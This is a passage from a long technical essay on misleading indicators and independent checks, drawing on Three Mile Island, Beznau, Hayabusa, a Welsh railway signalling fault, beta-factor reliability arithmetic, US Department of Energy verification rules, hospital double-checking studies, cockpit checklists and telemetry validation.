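The Davis-Besse operators had also made the mistake of turning off the emergency cooling. According to the President's Commission, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident that the same action in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

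Operators responded faster still at Beznau Unit 1, a Westinghouse-designed reactor in Switzerland. Ross (1979), in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, sent American plant operators Westinghouse's and the Swiss plant's reports on the incident, along with an NRC memo. On August 20, 1974, one of the plant's two turbines tripped, and the valves that should have carried away its excess steam stayed shut. Pressure in the reactor rose and both relief valves opened. One closed about 11 seconds later, as it should have, but the other stuck open.

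The pressurizer filled, as it later would at Three Mile Island. But two to three minutes after the reactor shut down, an operator closed the isolation valve, Beznau's equivalent of the block valve. The plant lost about 1.8 cubic meters of coolant, and its fuel was undamaged.

The reason for the operator's speed is less certain. The NRC memo in Ross's package, written by Ashok Thadani in May 1979, draws on a telephone call with the Swiss authorities. According to the memo, the operator had seen pressure and temperature rise in the relief tank (the equivalent of the drain tank) and had an "open" indication from a switch on the valve's stem. To Thadani, these indications appeared to have given the operator enough information to assess the problem quickly.

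The Rogovin draft confirms the two to three minutes but not the explanation. The extract that Denton released says there was no indication of what had made the operators recognize the open valve so soon. The plant's 1974 report mentions several alarms from the relief tank and records that the operator recognized the failure, but it doesn't explain how. The Westinghouse engineers recommended adding separate alarms to show for certain whether each relief valve had opened, which suggests that the existing indications may have been inconclusive.

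So Beznau is reasonable evidence that measurements from the valve and the tank can lead to a quick diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the switch on the stem was needed for it, because the tank readings might have been enough.

The way the valve broke also shows that a direct indication depends on where engineers mount the sensor. A cast-iron frame called the yoke held the actuator to the valve body. The yoke broke on both sides, and the upper part rose about 2.5 centimeters, the valve's normal stroke. With nothing to hold the actuator down, its spring could no longer push the valve shut.

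A switch fixed to the valve body would correctly show that the stem was still raised. But a switch fixed to the actuator might show "closed", because the actuator had risen by as much as the stem should have dropped. Thadani's memo reports an "open" indication but doesn't mention what the switch was attached to.

News of the incident spread slowly. In *Additional Precursor Event* (July 1979), Lanning told a colleague on the Rogovin inquiry that the Beznau incident could have provided some insight into how the pressurizer level behaves when a relief valve sticks open, and suggested finding out whether Westinghouse had ever reported it to the NRC or its customers. Ross's package reached American plants that September, five years after the incident and six months after Three Mile Island.

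### What the United States required afterwards

The NRC then required all plants with operating licenses and all applicants for them to show the position of these relief and safety valves in the control room. NRC's *Reactor coolant system relief and safety valves testing requirements* lists this as item II.D.3 of the action plan that followed the accident. NUREG-0737, the 1980 document that clarified the plan, allows either a signal from a reliable device that detects the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the pipe beyond it, so a light driven by the control signal does not qualify.

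The second option, an effect check, can detect a valve that has moved to its closed position but still leaks, as the helium valve on the Peregrine lander did, and it would work however the valve broke. A position switch can detect an open valve even when there is too little pressure to drive a noticeable flow. Plants that have both can compare the two readings.

### Hayabusa's missing projectile

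JAXA, Japan's space agency, designed the Hayabusa probe to collect material from the asteroid Itokawa. The probe would touch the surface with a horn about a meter long and fire a small metal projectile down it, sending fragments up the horn into a collection chamber. Radio signals took about 16 minutes to reach Earth, so Hayabusa had to carry out the whole sequence by itself.

On November 26, 2005, the probe touched down for the second time. Its telemetry showed that the onboard sequence had run through the command to fire the projectile, and JAXA announced that the sampling appeared to have succeeded. A thruster leak and communication problems then made it harder for controllers to retrieve detailed records. In early December, after studying more of the data, JAXA reported that it could not confirm a normal firing and that the projectile had probably not fired.

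The first announcement was based on evidence that the firing sequence had run. Software can issue a firing command and move on to the next step whether or not the charge goes off. Similarly, the indicator at Three Mile Island showed only that the control system had signaled the relief valve to close.

The firing itself is hard to confirm, because the current that sets off the charge can start and stop between two telemetry samples. A shock sensor on the horn could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the firing circuit. Without such measurements, the most anyone can report at the time is "command issued, firing unconfirmed".

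Hayabusa returned to Earth in June 2010, and that November JAXA confirmed that its capsule contained about 1,500 tiny grains from Itokawa. The sampling mechanism had probably failed, but the touchdowns had probably stirred up enough dust for some of it to drift into the horn. The grains therefore show that Hayabusa collected material, but not that the projectile fired.

### How a speed limit reached a train in Wales

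In the third case, the software was supposed to measure and display the actual state. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), an investigation by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how the display came to show seven speed restrictions that no longer existed.

The Cambrian lines have no trackside signals. A control center in Machynlleth radios each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a certain stretch of track up to certain speeds. A screen in the cab shows the driver the current speed limit, and equipment on the train enforces it.

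Some of these limits are temporary. In 2017 there were seven, all on the coast line and near level crossings, where people needed more time to see an approaching train. Suppose someone at a crossing can see a train from 200 meters away. At 30 km/h, the train takes 24 seconds to arrive, but at 80 km/h it takes only 9.

A restriction reached the train in several steps:

1. A signaller typed its location and speed into a terminal in the control room.
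2. A computer called the GEST server saved a copy, converted the location into the form that the next computer used, and sent it on.
3. The radio block center, the computer that creates movement authorities, stored the restriction in its memory.
4. The radio block center included the restriction in the movement authorities it sent to trains.
5. The train's equipment displayed the limit and enforced it.

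The radio block center also reported back the restrictions it was holding, and the GEST server compared them with what the signallers had entered. The signallers' terminal marked the restrictions on a map of the line, with green flags if the two matched and red flags if they didn't. A green flag was therefore meant to be much more reliable than the light at Three Mile Island, because it depended on a report from the computer that applied the restriction.

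### The restart that lost seven restrictions

Just after 11:00 p.m. on October 19, 2017, the radio block center detected a conflict between movement authorities and restarted itself. Its designers had intended such restarts as a safe response to unexpected events, and they were happening 10 to 12 times a year.

A restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from the radio block center's memory, but not the layout of the line or its permanent speed limits. The GEST server had to send the temporary restrictions again after a restart, but that night it sent none. The radio block center therefore issued movement authorities as if there were no temporary restrictions, and trains could run at the normal line speed.

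RAIB traced this to the structure of the GEST server's software, which ran several smaller programs, called threads, at the same time. One thread exchanged data with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block center. A third, the Operation thread, passed data between them and made the comparison that determined the color of the flags.

The Operation thread had stopped, but the other two were still running. Every half second, they exchanged messages with the equipment at their own ends to confirm that the links were working, and an alarm would have sounded if either link had failed. Both links were working and nothing monitored the Operation thread between them, so no alarm sounded.

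The flags stayed green because the Operation thread was designed to send restriction data to the terminal only when something had changed. Once the thread stopped, it sent nothing, and the terminal kept showing the last data it had received, from before the restart. The software should also have disabled the button for resuming service if the restrictions did not match, but with the Operation thread stopped, it left the button active.

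The thread had probably stopped because of a corrupted database. The server held two versions of each restriction under the same identity code, one for the terminal and one for the radio block center. In laboratory tests, the Operation thread stopped when it tried to read codes that no longer matched. RAIB could not prove that this had happened in Machynlleth, because staff trying to restore the service had deleted the database and the system had overwritten its logs. But testing revealed no other failure that fitted the evidence.

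The thread may have stopped well before October 19. The previous restart, on September 27, had restored all the restrictions correctly, so any corruption came later. A stopped thread would have done no immediate harm, because the radio block center would still have had the right restrictions in memory and kept sending them to trains. The green flags would have been correct until the next restart erased the memory and left the flags unchanged.

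### Why the signallers' check could not catch it

After every restart, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list before allowing trains to run. The restrictions matched the list, the button was active, and they resumed service at about 11:19 p.m.

The system's safety depended on this check. European requirements called for safety integrity level 4, the highest, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The GEST server met only level 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, meant to make up the difference by having a person check each upload.

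The signallers' check was not independent of the software that sent the data, because they could see only what the Operation thread had passed to their terminal. If the thread was working, it would upload the restrictions and report on them correctly, but if it stopped, the upload failed and the terminal kept its old green flags. The signallers were then comparing their printed list with outdated information. A single fault had caused both the upload and the check on it to fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

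The check was not useless. It could have caught a restriction that a signaller had typed incorrectly, or one that the radio block center had stored incorrectly while the Operation thread was running. But it had no chance of catching the failure of the thread itself, however careful the signallers were. (The next section covers how much a shared fault reduces the value of a second check.)

This flaw passed through several stages of design and approval. The written requirements stated that the terminal should always show the restrictions in force, but not that this information should travel by a separate path from the upload. Engineers in France wrote the requirements and a team in Spain wrote the software, and RAIB thought the Spanish team was probably unaware that the paths had to be separate. The hazard analysis recorded that the display must always agree with the radio block center, but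 the corresponding test did not check what happened if part of the software failed.

The supplier had also been developing a similar system for a French high-speed line. There, it changed the radio block center to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory, because checking them by hand after each restart would have been awkward. It could have fixed the fault in Wales the same way but considered this unnecessary because the signallers were already checking the display.

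A few signs of trouble did not depend on the flags' final color. In a normal restart, the flags turned red, disappeared, and came back one at a time as the server reloaded each restriction. With the Operation thread stopped, they all came back at once. The server would also have briefly shown an error message, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' instructions nor their training covered these signs.

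If a signaller had tried to add or edit a restriction, the terminal would have exposed the fault by showing an error stating that it could not communicate. Rereading a display that has shown the same thing for weeks reveals very little about whether it is still connected.

### Three drivers and then a fourth

Trains started running at 7:17 the next morning, and the drivers of the first three on the affected line did not report anything wrong. The fourth was the 8:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli. At about 10:02, between Barmouth and Llanaber, it approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit should have been 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and after passing the crossing the driver reported that the information on the cab screen was wrong.

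The drivers' knowledge was a more independent check than the signallers' display because it came from weekly notices, which did not pass through the GEST server. Drivers had to read about temporary restrictions in these notices and report any that were missing from the cab screen. But the check was weak. Three of the four drivers reported nothing, and the fourth reported the problem only after the train had passed the crossing. RAIB pointed out that staff rely heavily on the speeds the system provides, which may override what they remember from the notices. Drivers also get little practice in noticing missing limits when the screen shows correct ones every day.

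The flags continued to mislead people during the repair. A technician restarted the radio block center at about 10:11 and tried several other resets, but the restrictions did not return. When staff sent a test train along the line, the flags in the control room were green, but the train received no temporary restrictions. A support engineer at Ansaldo then advised the technician to delete the database and have the restrictions typed in again. A second test train ran slowly through the area while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared on the cab screen, and normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m.

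### What changed on the Cambrian line

At first, the control center required staff to enter all the restrictions by hand after every restart and verify them with a test train. It later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart, after which staff checked the upload against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions.

The permanent fix was the one the French line already had. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, confirms that the radio block center now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Network Rail, which owns the line, has used the new system since May 2022, and tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur. However, the regulator noted that testing cannot guarantee how software will behave in every situation, so the claim that the software is safe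 rests mainly on its developers having followed the relevant standards.

With the change, the restrictions no longer need to be reloaded, so signallers don't have to confirm that a reload worked. This is a better solution than asking them to check the same display more carefully.

High Speed 1, the British line from London to the Channel Tunnel, avoided the problem with a different arrangement, according to its operator's account in Stewart's letter. If the control system restarts, it rebuilds its display from the equipment that applies the restrictions rather than from its previous display. If that equipment restarts, it automatically applies all the remotely controlled protections in its area, so trains may run more slowly than necessary until someone resolves the issue. On the Cambrian line, losing the data removed the restrictions, so the trains' permitted speeds looked normal to anyone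 who did not already know the limits.

### Tracing an indication to its source

These cases suggest testing any important indication by tracing it back to the physical thing that drives it. An operator or engineer can start at the lamp or flag and find what sends it a signal, then what drives that, until they reach something that moves, flows or heats up. If the trace ends instead at a command or a stored value, the label should say so. The light at Three Mile Island would have been accurate all morning if its label had read "power to relief valve".

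A trace can also show that a good indication confirms less than people assume. Even when the Operation thread was working, a green flag on the Cambrian line showed only what was in the radio block center's memory. Confirming that a train had received the restriction required a reading from the train, so the repair ended with a driver checking a cab screen.

Engineers should find out what the display would show if any one link between it and the system failed. An unlit lamp may mean that a valve has closed, that the lamp's power has failed or that the bulb has burned out. If a flag stays green when data stops arriving, the display needs to show when it last received an update. When one indication is used to check another, engineers should trace the path of each and look for shared components.

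This is harder with software than with a lamp, because software has no wires to trace. Few records of the original GEST design had survived, so engineers at Hitachi, which had taken over the supplier, had to work out how the software operated from the software itself. They then built a replica of the system and stopped its Operation thread. The replica still appeared to operate normally, just as the real system had. An engineer could have run the same experiment before the signalling system entered full service in 2011, without knowing about corrupted databases.

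## How much does a second check add?

A second check catches most of what the first one misses if the two tend to miss different faults, but adds almost nothing if they miss the same ones. The Cambrian line's signallers gained almost nothing from their check because it depended on the same software thread as the upload it was meant to confirm.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose 1 operation in 100 has a fault, so p = 0.01. A checker inspects the result and misses 1 fault in 20, so m = 0.05. The probability that an operation ends with an undetected fault is p × m = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

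Adding another equally good checker lowers the probability to p × m² = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000, if the two are fully independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. This is rarely true in practice. Both people may be reading the same faded label or working from the same wrong drawing, and two copies of the same AI model may miss the same errors (a later section covers AI agents that check each other).

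Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model. It dates from the 1970s, when engineers needed to estimate how often a reactor's backup equipment would fail along with the equipment it backed up. The model assumes that a fixed share of failures, β, affects both at once. Applied to checks, it gives the probability of an undetected fault as:

p × [βm + ((1 − β)m)²]

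The term βm is the chance of a miss common to both checks, and the squared term is the chance that both miss independently. With β = 0.1, these are 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.002025. Their sum, multiplied by 0.01, is about 0.00007, or 1 in 14,000.

The second check makes undetected faults about 7 times rarer. Full independence would have made them 20 times rarer. Common misses account for about 70 percent of the remaining risk, even though they make up only a tenth of each checker's misses.

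| Arrangement | Probability of an undetected fault | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| One check | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two checks, β = 0 | 0.000025 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Two checks, β = 0.1 | 0.00007 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Two checks, β = 0.5 | 0.00026 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Two checks, β = 1 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |

More checks of the same kind soon stop helping. If all the checkers share the common misses, a third checker lowers the probability from 0.00007 to about 0.00005, and adding more can't bring it below p × β × m = 0.00005. Lowering it further requires a better check or a different kind of check.

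### What the model leaves out

In the model, all faults are equally hard to find. If checkers instead miss 1 percent of easy faults and 9 percent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the average miss rate is still 5 percent. But even if two checkers never influence each other, they will both miss a fault with probability (0.01² + 0.09²) ÷ 2 = 0.0041, not 0.0025, because the hard faults are hard for both of them.

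The model also treats the fault and the check as independent events. A confusing label can lead an operator to turn the wrong valve and the checker to approve it, so the checker is most likely to miss the faults that the label causes. The model has no term for checkers who disturb the equipment, faults that develop after the checks are finished, or people who work less carefully because they know someone will check.

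β is also hard to measure. In the example, 100,000 operations would produce only about 7 faults that both checkers missed, and people might never learn of them. An analyst who uses β = 0.1 for two people is usually relying on judgment, so the result is best read as a warning about how much a little dependence between checkers reduces the benefit of a second check.

### Independent verification at nuclear facilities

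The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) advises the contractors who run most of the department's nuclear facilities on how to keep a check separate from the work. It defines independent verification as a check by a separate qualified person that an operation, or the position of a component, meets established criteria. Even people experienced with the equipment need training in how to check each type of component before they qualify as verifiers.

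The guide recommends separating the check from the work in both time and distance. In its example, a verifier watches an operator read the procedure, check a label, operate a component and mark off the step. Everything looks right, so the verifier assumes it is, but the operator may have misread the procedure or the label. A verifier who arrives later, finds the component from the procedure and reads the label without having watched the operator is likely to notice the mistake.

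The U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations Assessment Field Handbook* (2014) has department staff assess whether two checks are independent by observing the people who do them. The two people should check a component at different times, and neither should be able to see the other do it.

Some work has to be checked as it is done. If a cover's bolts have to be tightened in a particular order, the finished cover won't show whether they were. Workers usually set a valve partway open by closing it and counting the turns as they open it, so a verifier who repeated this would replace the original setting with a new one. And if connecting a wire to the wrong terminal could shut down a reactor, someone has to catch the mistake before the wire is connected.

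In these cases the U.S. Department of Energy allows concurrent dual verification, in which the operator and verifier each identify the component and agree on what to do, and the verifier then watches the operation. An earlier revision of the department's *Conduct of Operations* (2010) order describes how to preserve some independence even then. The operator closes the valve, and the verifier confirms that it is closed. The verifier then silently counts the turns as the operator reopens it, and each of them records the position separately.

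Watching the operator work can prevent a mistake, while a later check only finds one after it has left the equipment in the wrong state. But a verifier who watches sees the work from the operator's point of view, which probably raises β.

### How the verifier checks a valve

The department prefers a physical check. According to the 1993 guide, the verifier tries to turn a manual valve in the closed direction. The valve won't move if it is already closed, but an open valve will move slightly, and the verifier then returns it to its original position. The verifier should never open a closed valve to test it, because even a slight opening could release hazardous material into the pipe beyond.

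A verifier who finds a valve in the wrong position should stop and tell a supervisor rather than correct it, because the verifier may be the one who is mistaken, for example by standing at the wrong valve. This rule also keeps the check from introducing new faults.

The physical test also has weaknesses. According to the assessment handbook, a jammed valve won't turn whether it is open or closed, and a position indicator may have come loose from the part of the valve it is supposed to represent. The handbook recommends confirming what the equipment actually does. For example, scientists who work with dangerous materials under a fume hood may attach small pieces of tissue paper to the hood's sliding window. If the paper moves inward, the hood is drawing air, which can't be confirmed from the fan switch being on or the sound of the motor.

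The department's concept of independence applies mainly to people. Workers tag equipment so that nobody operates it during maintenance. Under the guide, the verifier uses the same procedures, drawings, checklists and labels as the person who did the tagging. If the drawing is wrong, both will tag the wrong valve, even if they are careful. Elsewhere, the guide addresses this by recommending separate reviews of the procedures.

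Before starting a reactor, operators estimate how far they will have to withdraw the control rods for the chain reaction to sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this estimate until the startup was underway. The department responded by requiring two independent calculations or, if a computer does the calculation, two independent determinations of the inputs. Determining the inputs twice catches a mistyped number but not an error in the program, since both sets of inputs may go through the same code.

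### When a second person is unnecessary

Checking everything twice would take too much time, so the 1993 guide limits independent verification to equipment that matters for nuclear safety, health and the environment, or the facility's main job. It calls for the check when such equipment is most likely to be in the wrong state, such as after maintenance or a test, and also when equipment is taken out of service. If workers isolate one of a safety system's two pumps for repair, for example, someone should verify that they haven't isolated the other by mistake.

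A component can be exempt from a second check if a wrong position would not affect the system, or if an alarm or reliable position indicator would immediately alert an operator to the wrong position. It can also be exempt if checking it would expose someone to significant radiation, but the facility should then find another method.

Indicator lights on a valve do not meet this standard by themselves. The guide notes that a sensor, its wiring or the display can fail, and that some such failures have gone unnoticed for a long time. Operators may use the lights together with measurements such as pressure and flow. Measurements alone can also mislead, because a circuit can have voltage from another power supply when a particular breaker is open, and fluid can flow through a valve that is only partly open.

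The guide's general rule is to verify equipment in person, and to rely on remote indicators only when hazards or other overriding factors prevent that. Controllers of an uncrewed spacecraft normally have to rely on remote indicators. They can copy the guide's rules about separating the people who check, but separation matters less when both people are looking at the same telemetry. The guide's advice for such cases, to combine remote indicators with other evidence, is more useful to them.

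### What the current orders require

The U.S. Department of Energy lists the 1993 guide as archived, and the assessment handbook is not mandatory. The current department-wide rules are in *Conduct of Operations* (2026), order 422.1A, which the department approved on August 5, 2026. The order applies to the three most hazardous categories of nuclear facility.

The new order requires each operator to establish practices that specify what needs independent verification, in which situations, how people should perform and document it, and whether concurrent dual verification is ever allowed and, if so, how to do it. It defines both kinds of verification much as the 1993 guide did. It does not mention time, distance or local checks.

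The 2010 order it replaced was more specific, at least in the earlier revision, with a long table of what an operator's procedures should contain. Each check had to identify the component and determine its required and actual positions. Procedures had to minimize contact between the two people, favor direct checks at the equipment over remote indications, and forbid verifiers from correcting what they found.

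The August 2025 order NE O 422.1, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2025), has a similar number to the department-wide order but is not a revision of it. It covers only the facilities and activities of the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, which follow it instead of the general order. It requires the same five things. For each requirement, the operator must cite the document that implements it or justify not implementing it. The 2026 order does not list NE O 422.1 among the directives it cancels.

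The 2010 order's detailed requirements may still apply for some time, because canceling an order does not change a contract that already includes it. Contractors remain bound until someone modifies their contracts. But a facility writing its procedures from the 2026 order alone could let the verifier stand beside the operator most of the time, as long as it specified this as its method.

None of these documents measures how well independent verification works. The 1993 guide cites industry experience that double-checking reduces unplanned events, but it gives no figures. Hospitals have produced more data on this.

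### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient, especially if the drug is dangerous in the wrong dose. In an independent double-check, each nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the other's answer. In a primed double-check, one nurse says something like "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" and the other agrees. Priming suggests the answer to the second nurse, just as asking "Is the valve closed?" suggests it to an astronaut.

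*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies found through a search of five databases: 10 observational studies, two randomized trials in hospitals and one randomized trial in a simulation. Only three were of good quality. One of those found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

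The most informative comparisons in the review were these:

| Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial on three geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking, 2.98 with single-checking | Some errors were counted only if staff reported them |
| Randomized trial of insulin injections, 5,238 doses | Odds of an error 15% lower with double-checking, but not significantly so after allowing for differences between nurses | Nurses reported their own errors in one group, while researchers searched records in the other |
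| Simulation with 43 pairs of nurses | 33% caught a wrong dose with double-checking and 9% without; 100% and 54% caught a wrong drug | The two groups handled different drugs |
| Observation of 1,058 doses given to 122 patients | Odds of an error 56% lower with double-checking | Researchers did not assign the checks at random |

Every result in the table points toward fewer errors with a second check, but the effects are smaller and less certain than the simple arithmetic suggests. On the geriatric wards, the error rate with double-checking was 71 percent of the rate with single-checking. Taken at face value, this means the second nurse missed about 70 percent of the errors that the first had missed, compared with 14 percent in the earlier example with β = 0.1. The trial can't show whether the nurses mostly missed the same errors or whether each was poor at finding errors, because both would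 produce the same number.

The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm, but this doesn't show that it is ineffective. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepted that good studies are scarce but defended the judicious use of independent double-checks. A check could also be worthwhile because it prevents a rare fatal overdose, an effect none of these studies was designed to detect.

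### What nurses do when the rules require two checks

A larger problem is that only 3 of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed, so most may not have tested independent checks at all. Observers in one children's hospital watched 2,000 doses and found that nurses double-checked most steps at least 90 percent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. A calculation is one of the easiest steps to check independently, since the second nurse needs only the prescription and the patient's weight.

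*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, published 2020, in print 2021) addressed this question directly. Observers in an Australian children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to more than 1,500 patients. They recorded whether each double-check was independent, primed, incomplete or absent. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

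Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses performed an independent one for only 36 (1 percent). About 92 percent of the checks were primed. Where the check was compulsory, double-checking was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none. With so few independent checks, the study provides very little evidence about how well they work.

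Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital made checking optional. These had fewer errors, with an odds ratio of 0.71. A nurse who asks for a check because something seems odd may be paying closer attention than one who is following a rule, and the colleague may take the request more seriously. Nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful in general. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

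In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check came too early or too late to stop some errors. It could have stopped 29 others, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and still passed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff looked for planted errors, participants completed a median of only 1 of the 7 double-check items. The most common was checking the dose, which 48 percent did.

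According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, the barriers to double-checking include frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A junior nurse may also hesitate to correct a senior one. The signature on the chart looks the same whether or not the check was done properly, so a manager who counts signatures will conclude that the rule is being followed. Similarly, a log entry reading "verified by second controller" doesn't show a remote operator whether the check was done properly.

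### Challenge and response in the cockpit

Airline pilots use a more structured method called challenge and response. Before takeoff, one pilot reads out a checklist item, such as "flaps", and another looks at the lever or gauge and answers with the setting. On most airliners the pilots have already set the controls from memory, in a fixed order, and they use the checklist to verify that work.

It is important to read the list and look at the gauge because pilots who run the checklist from memory are relying on the same memory they used to set the controls. An interruption that caused a pilot to skip the flaps may also cause that pilot to skip the checklist item about flaps.

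Two accidents in the United States show that a check can fail because the crew does not complete it or because they complete it without catching the error. In August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 did not complete the taxi checklist in Detroit and tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The crash killed 156 people. A year later, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 read the checklist in Dallas. The flight engineer called out the flaps and the first officer gave the normal answer for takeoff, but the flaps were not extended, and fourteen people died in the crash.

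Both aircraft had a warning horn that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but neither horn did. The horn was a good second check in principle because it relied on the position of the flaps instead of on the crew. In Detroit, the warning system had no electrical power. Nobody notices that a horn has failed until it should have sounded, so crews need to test it before they depend on it.

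In the 2010 NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Key Dismukes and Ben Berman reported on 60 ordinary airline flights observed from the cockpit's spare seat. They recorded 194 departures from checklist procedure, about 3 per flight. Pilots answered without looking, left out items, worked from memory, and started checklists late or not at all. In an earlier NASA study, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener found pilots reading out several items at once and getting the answers back together, which is closer to reciting a checklist than checking each item.

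Almost all of these flights were uneventful because the controls were nearly always in the right position already. This is probably why the habit develops. A pilot who has answered "set" a thousand times and been right every time learns that looking makes no difference. The observers counted departures from procedure, not missed faults, so their figures don't provide a value for m. The figures do show that trained professionals often skip part of a check, even with a written procedure and an observer behind them.

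### Can extra checks make a system less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards at nuclear facilities could backfire in three ways. He was writing about proposals to do so after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

An added check can itself cause a failure. A new guard, for example, might be working for the people the guards are meant to keep out. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such an insider, a force of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has about a 2 percent chance. If a single insider is enough to defeat the whole force, doubling its size roughly doubles that risk. Similarly, a person checking equipment might bump a switch, or a monitoring program that only needs to read telemetry might also have permission to send commands.

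People also do less when they know someone else is responsible too, which Sagan called social shirking. The background to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey of cancer nurses, lists diffused responsibility among the objections to double-checking, along with extra work and vulnerability to distraction. The person preparing a drug relies on the checker, while the checker assumes that a competent colleague has prepared it correctly.

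The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they believe they have protection. On the space shuttle Challenger, for example, each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals. When engineers worried about launching in cold weather in January 1986, the company that made the boosters recommended going ahead, partly on the grounds that the second seal would hold if the first failed. But the cold stiffened both seals, and hot gas burned past them.

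In the model from earlier in this section, with p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, two checks are better than one careful check until shirking raises each checker's miss rate from 5 percent to about 19 percent. If the person doing the work also becomes less careful, the second check's benefit disappears at a lower miss rate. With p at 0.02 and both miss rates at 20 percent, the probability of an undetected fault is about 0.001, twice the probability with a single careful checker and p at 0.01.

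The medication studies make a fourfold rise in misses believable. Still, Sagan's evidence is mainly cases and reasoning about incentives. It shows that redundancy can reduce safety, but not how often it does. No comparison in the hospital review showed significantly more errors with a second nurse.

### Making the second check different

The usual reply to Sagan is that these problems come from badly arranged redundancy, and that separating the checkers and having them use different methods limits the problems. Separation limits both shirking and the checkers' influence on each other. When two people sign the same line, each can avoid responsibility by relying on the other. If they each write down a valve's position before seeing the other's answer, neither can simply agree, and a supervisor can see who got it wrong.

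Organizations can also test the checkers. Software for airport X-ray machines adds false images of weapons to scans of real bags, which gives screeners something to find and shows their managers how often they miss it. This measures m directly, which almost no other practice in this section does. A control center could similarly plant errors in a simulator, which would be safer than planting them in live telemetry.

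Separation is less effective against faults that are hard for everyone to see, or against errors in a shared drawing or sensor. A different method helps in these cases, even if it is weaker. Suppose a position switch on a remote valve misses 5 percent of faults. A second controller who reads the same switch is a poor second check, because most of the misses will come from the switch itself. If half the misses are common to both controllers, the model gives a probability of an undetected fault of about 0.00026. A pressure reading from another sensor may be much cruder and miss 20 percent of faults, but if its misses are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001.

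Using a different method also addresses part of Sagan's concern about shirking, since a pressure sensor works the same whether or not there is another check. Overcompensation is still a concern. A controller who trusts the pressure reading may stop looking closely at the switch, and a supervisor may approve riskier operations because there are now two measurements. Operators can limit this by regularly testing each check separately and by setting the operation's limits as if one of the checks might not be working.

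## How can an operator tell that the telemetry itself is wrong?

An operator can test a reading by comparing it with what the equipment could physically produce, with other sensors, with the clock, with the result of a small deliberate action, or with the laws of physics. Each test misses some errors, and a failed test may be a false alarm. The operator also has to judge how likely a fault is when a reading looks wrong, and decide what to do when two sources disagree.

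### Range and rate of change

The simplest test rejects impossible values, such as a tank that is 120 percent full. A stricter test also rejects values that could not have been reached in the time since the previous reading.

The battery in the earlier heater example needs about 10,000 joules to warm by 1°C. If its temperature reading jumps by 5°C in 10 seconds, the sensor has probably failed, because a real rise that fast would take 50,000 joules, or 5,000 watts, and the heater supplies only 56 watts. But a battery with an internal short circuit can also release heat very quickly, and software that deleted the reading as impossible would hide the start of a fire. Software should instead mark a reading that fails a range or rate test as doubtful and leave it on the screen.

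Range tests also pass any wrong value that is plausible. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) examines five years of major outages on a large cloud provider's network, where a central controller routes traffic using a map of the working links and an estimate of demand. In more than a third of the outages, the controller worked correctly but had received wrong inputs. The operators' range tests often passed these inputs because the values could have been true at another time.

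*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these outages in detail. The software that assembled the map did not wait for every router to reply, so about a third of the network's capacity was missing from the map. The map still passed the controller's checks that neither the whole map nor any region was empty. The controller then held back traffic that the network had room to carry.

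Tighter limits might have rejected that map, but they could also reject an accurate one after a disaster that disabled many routers at once, when the controller would need it most.

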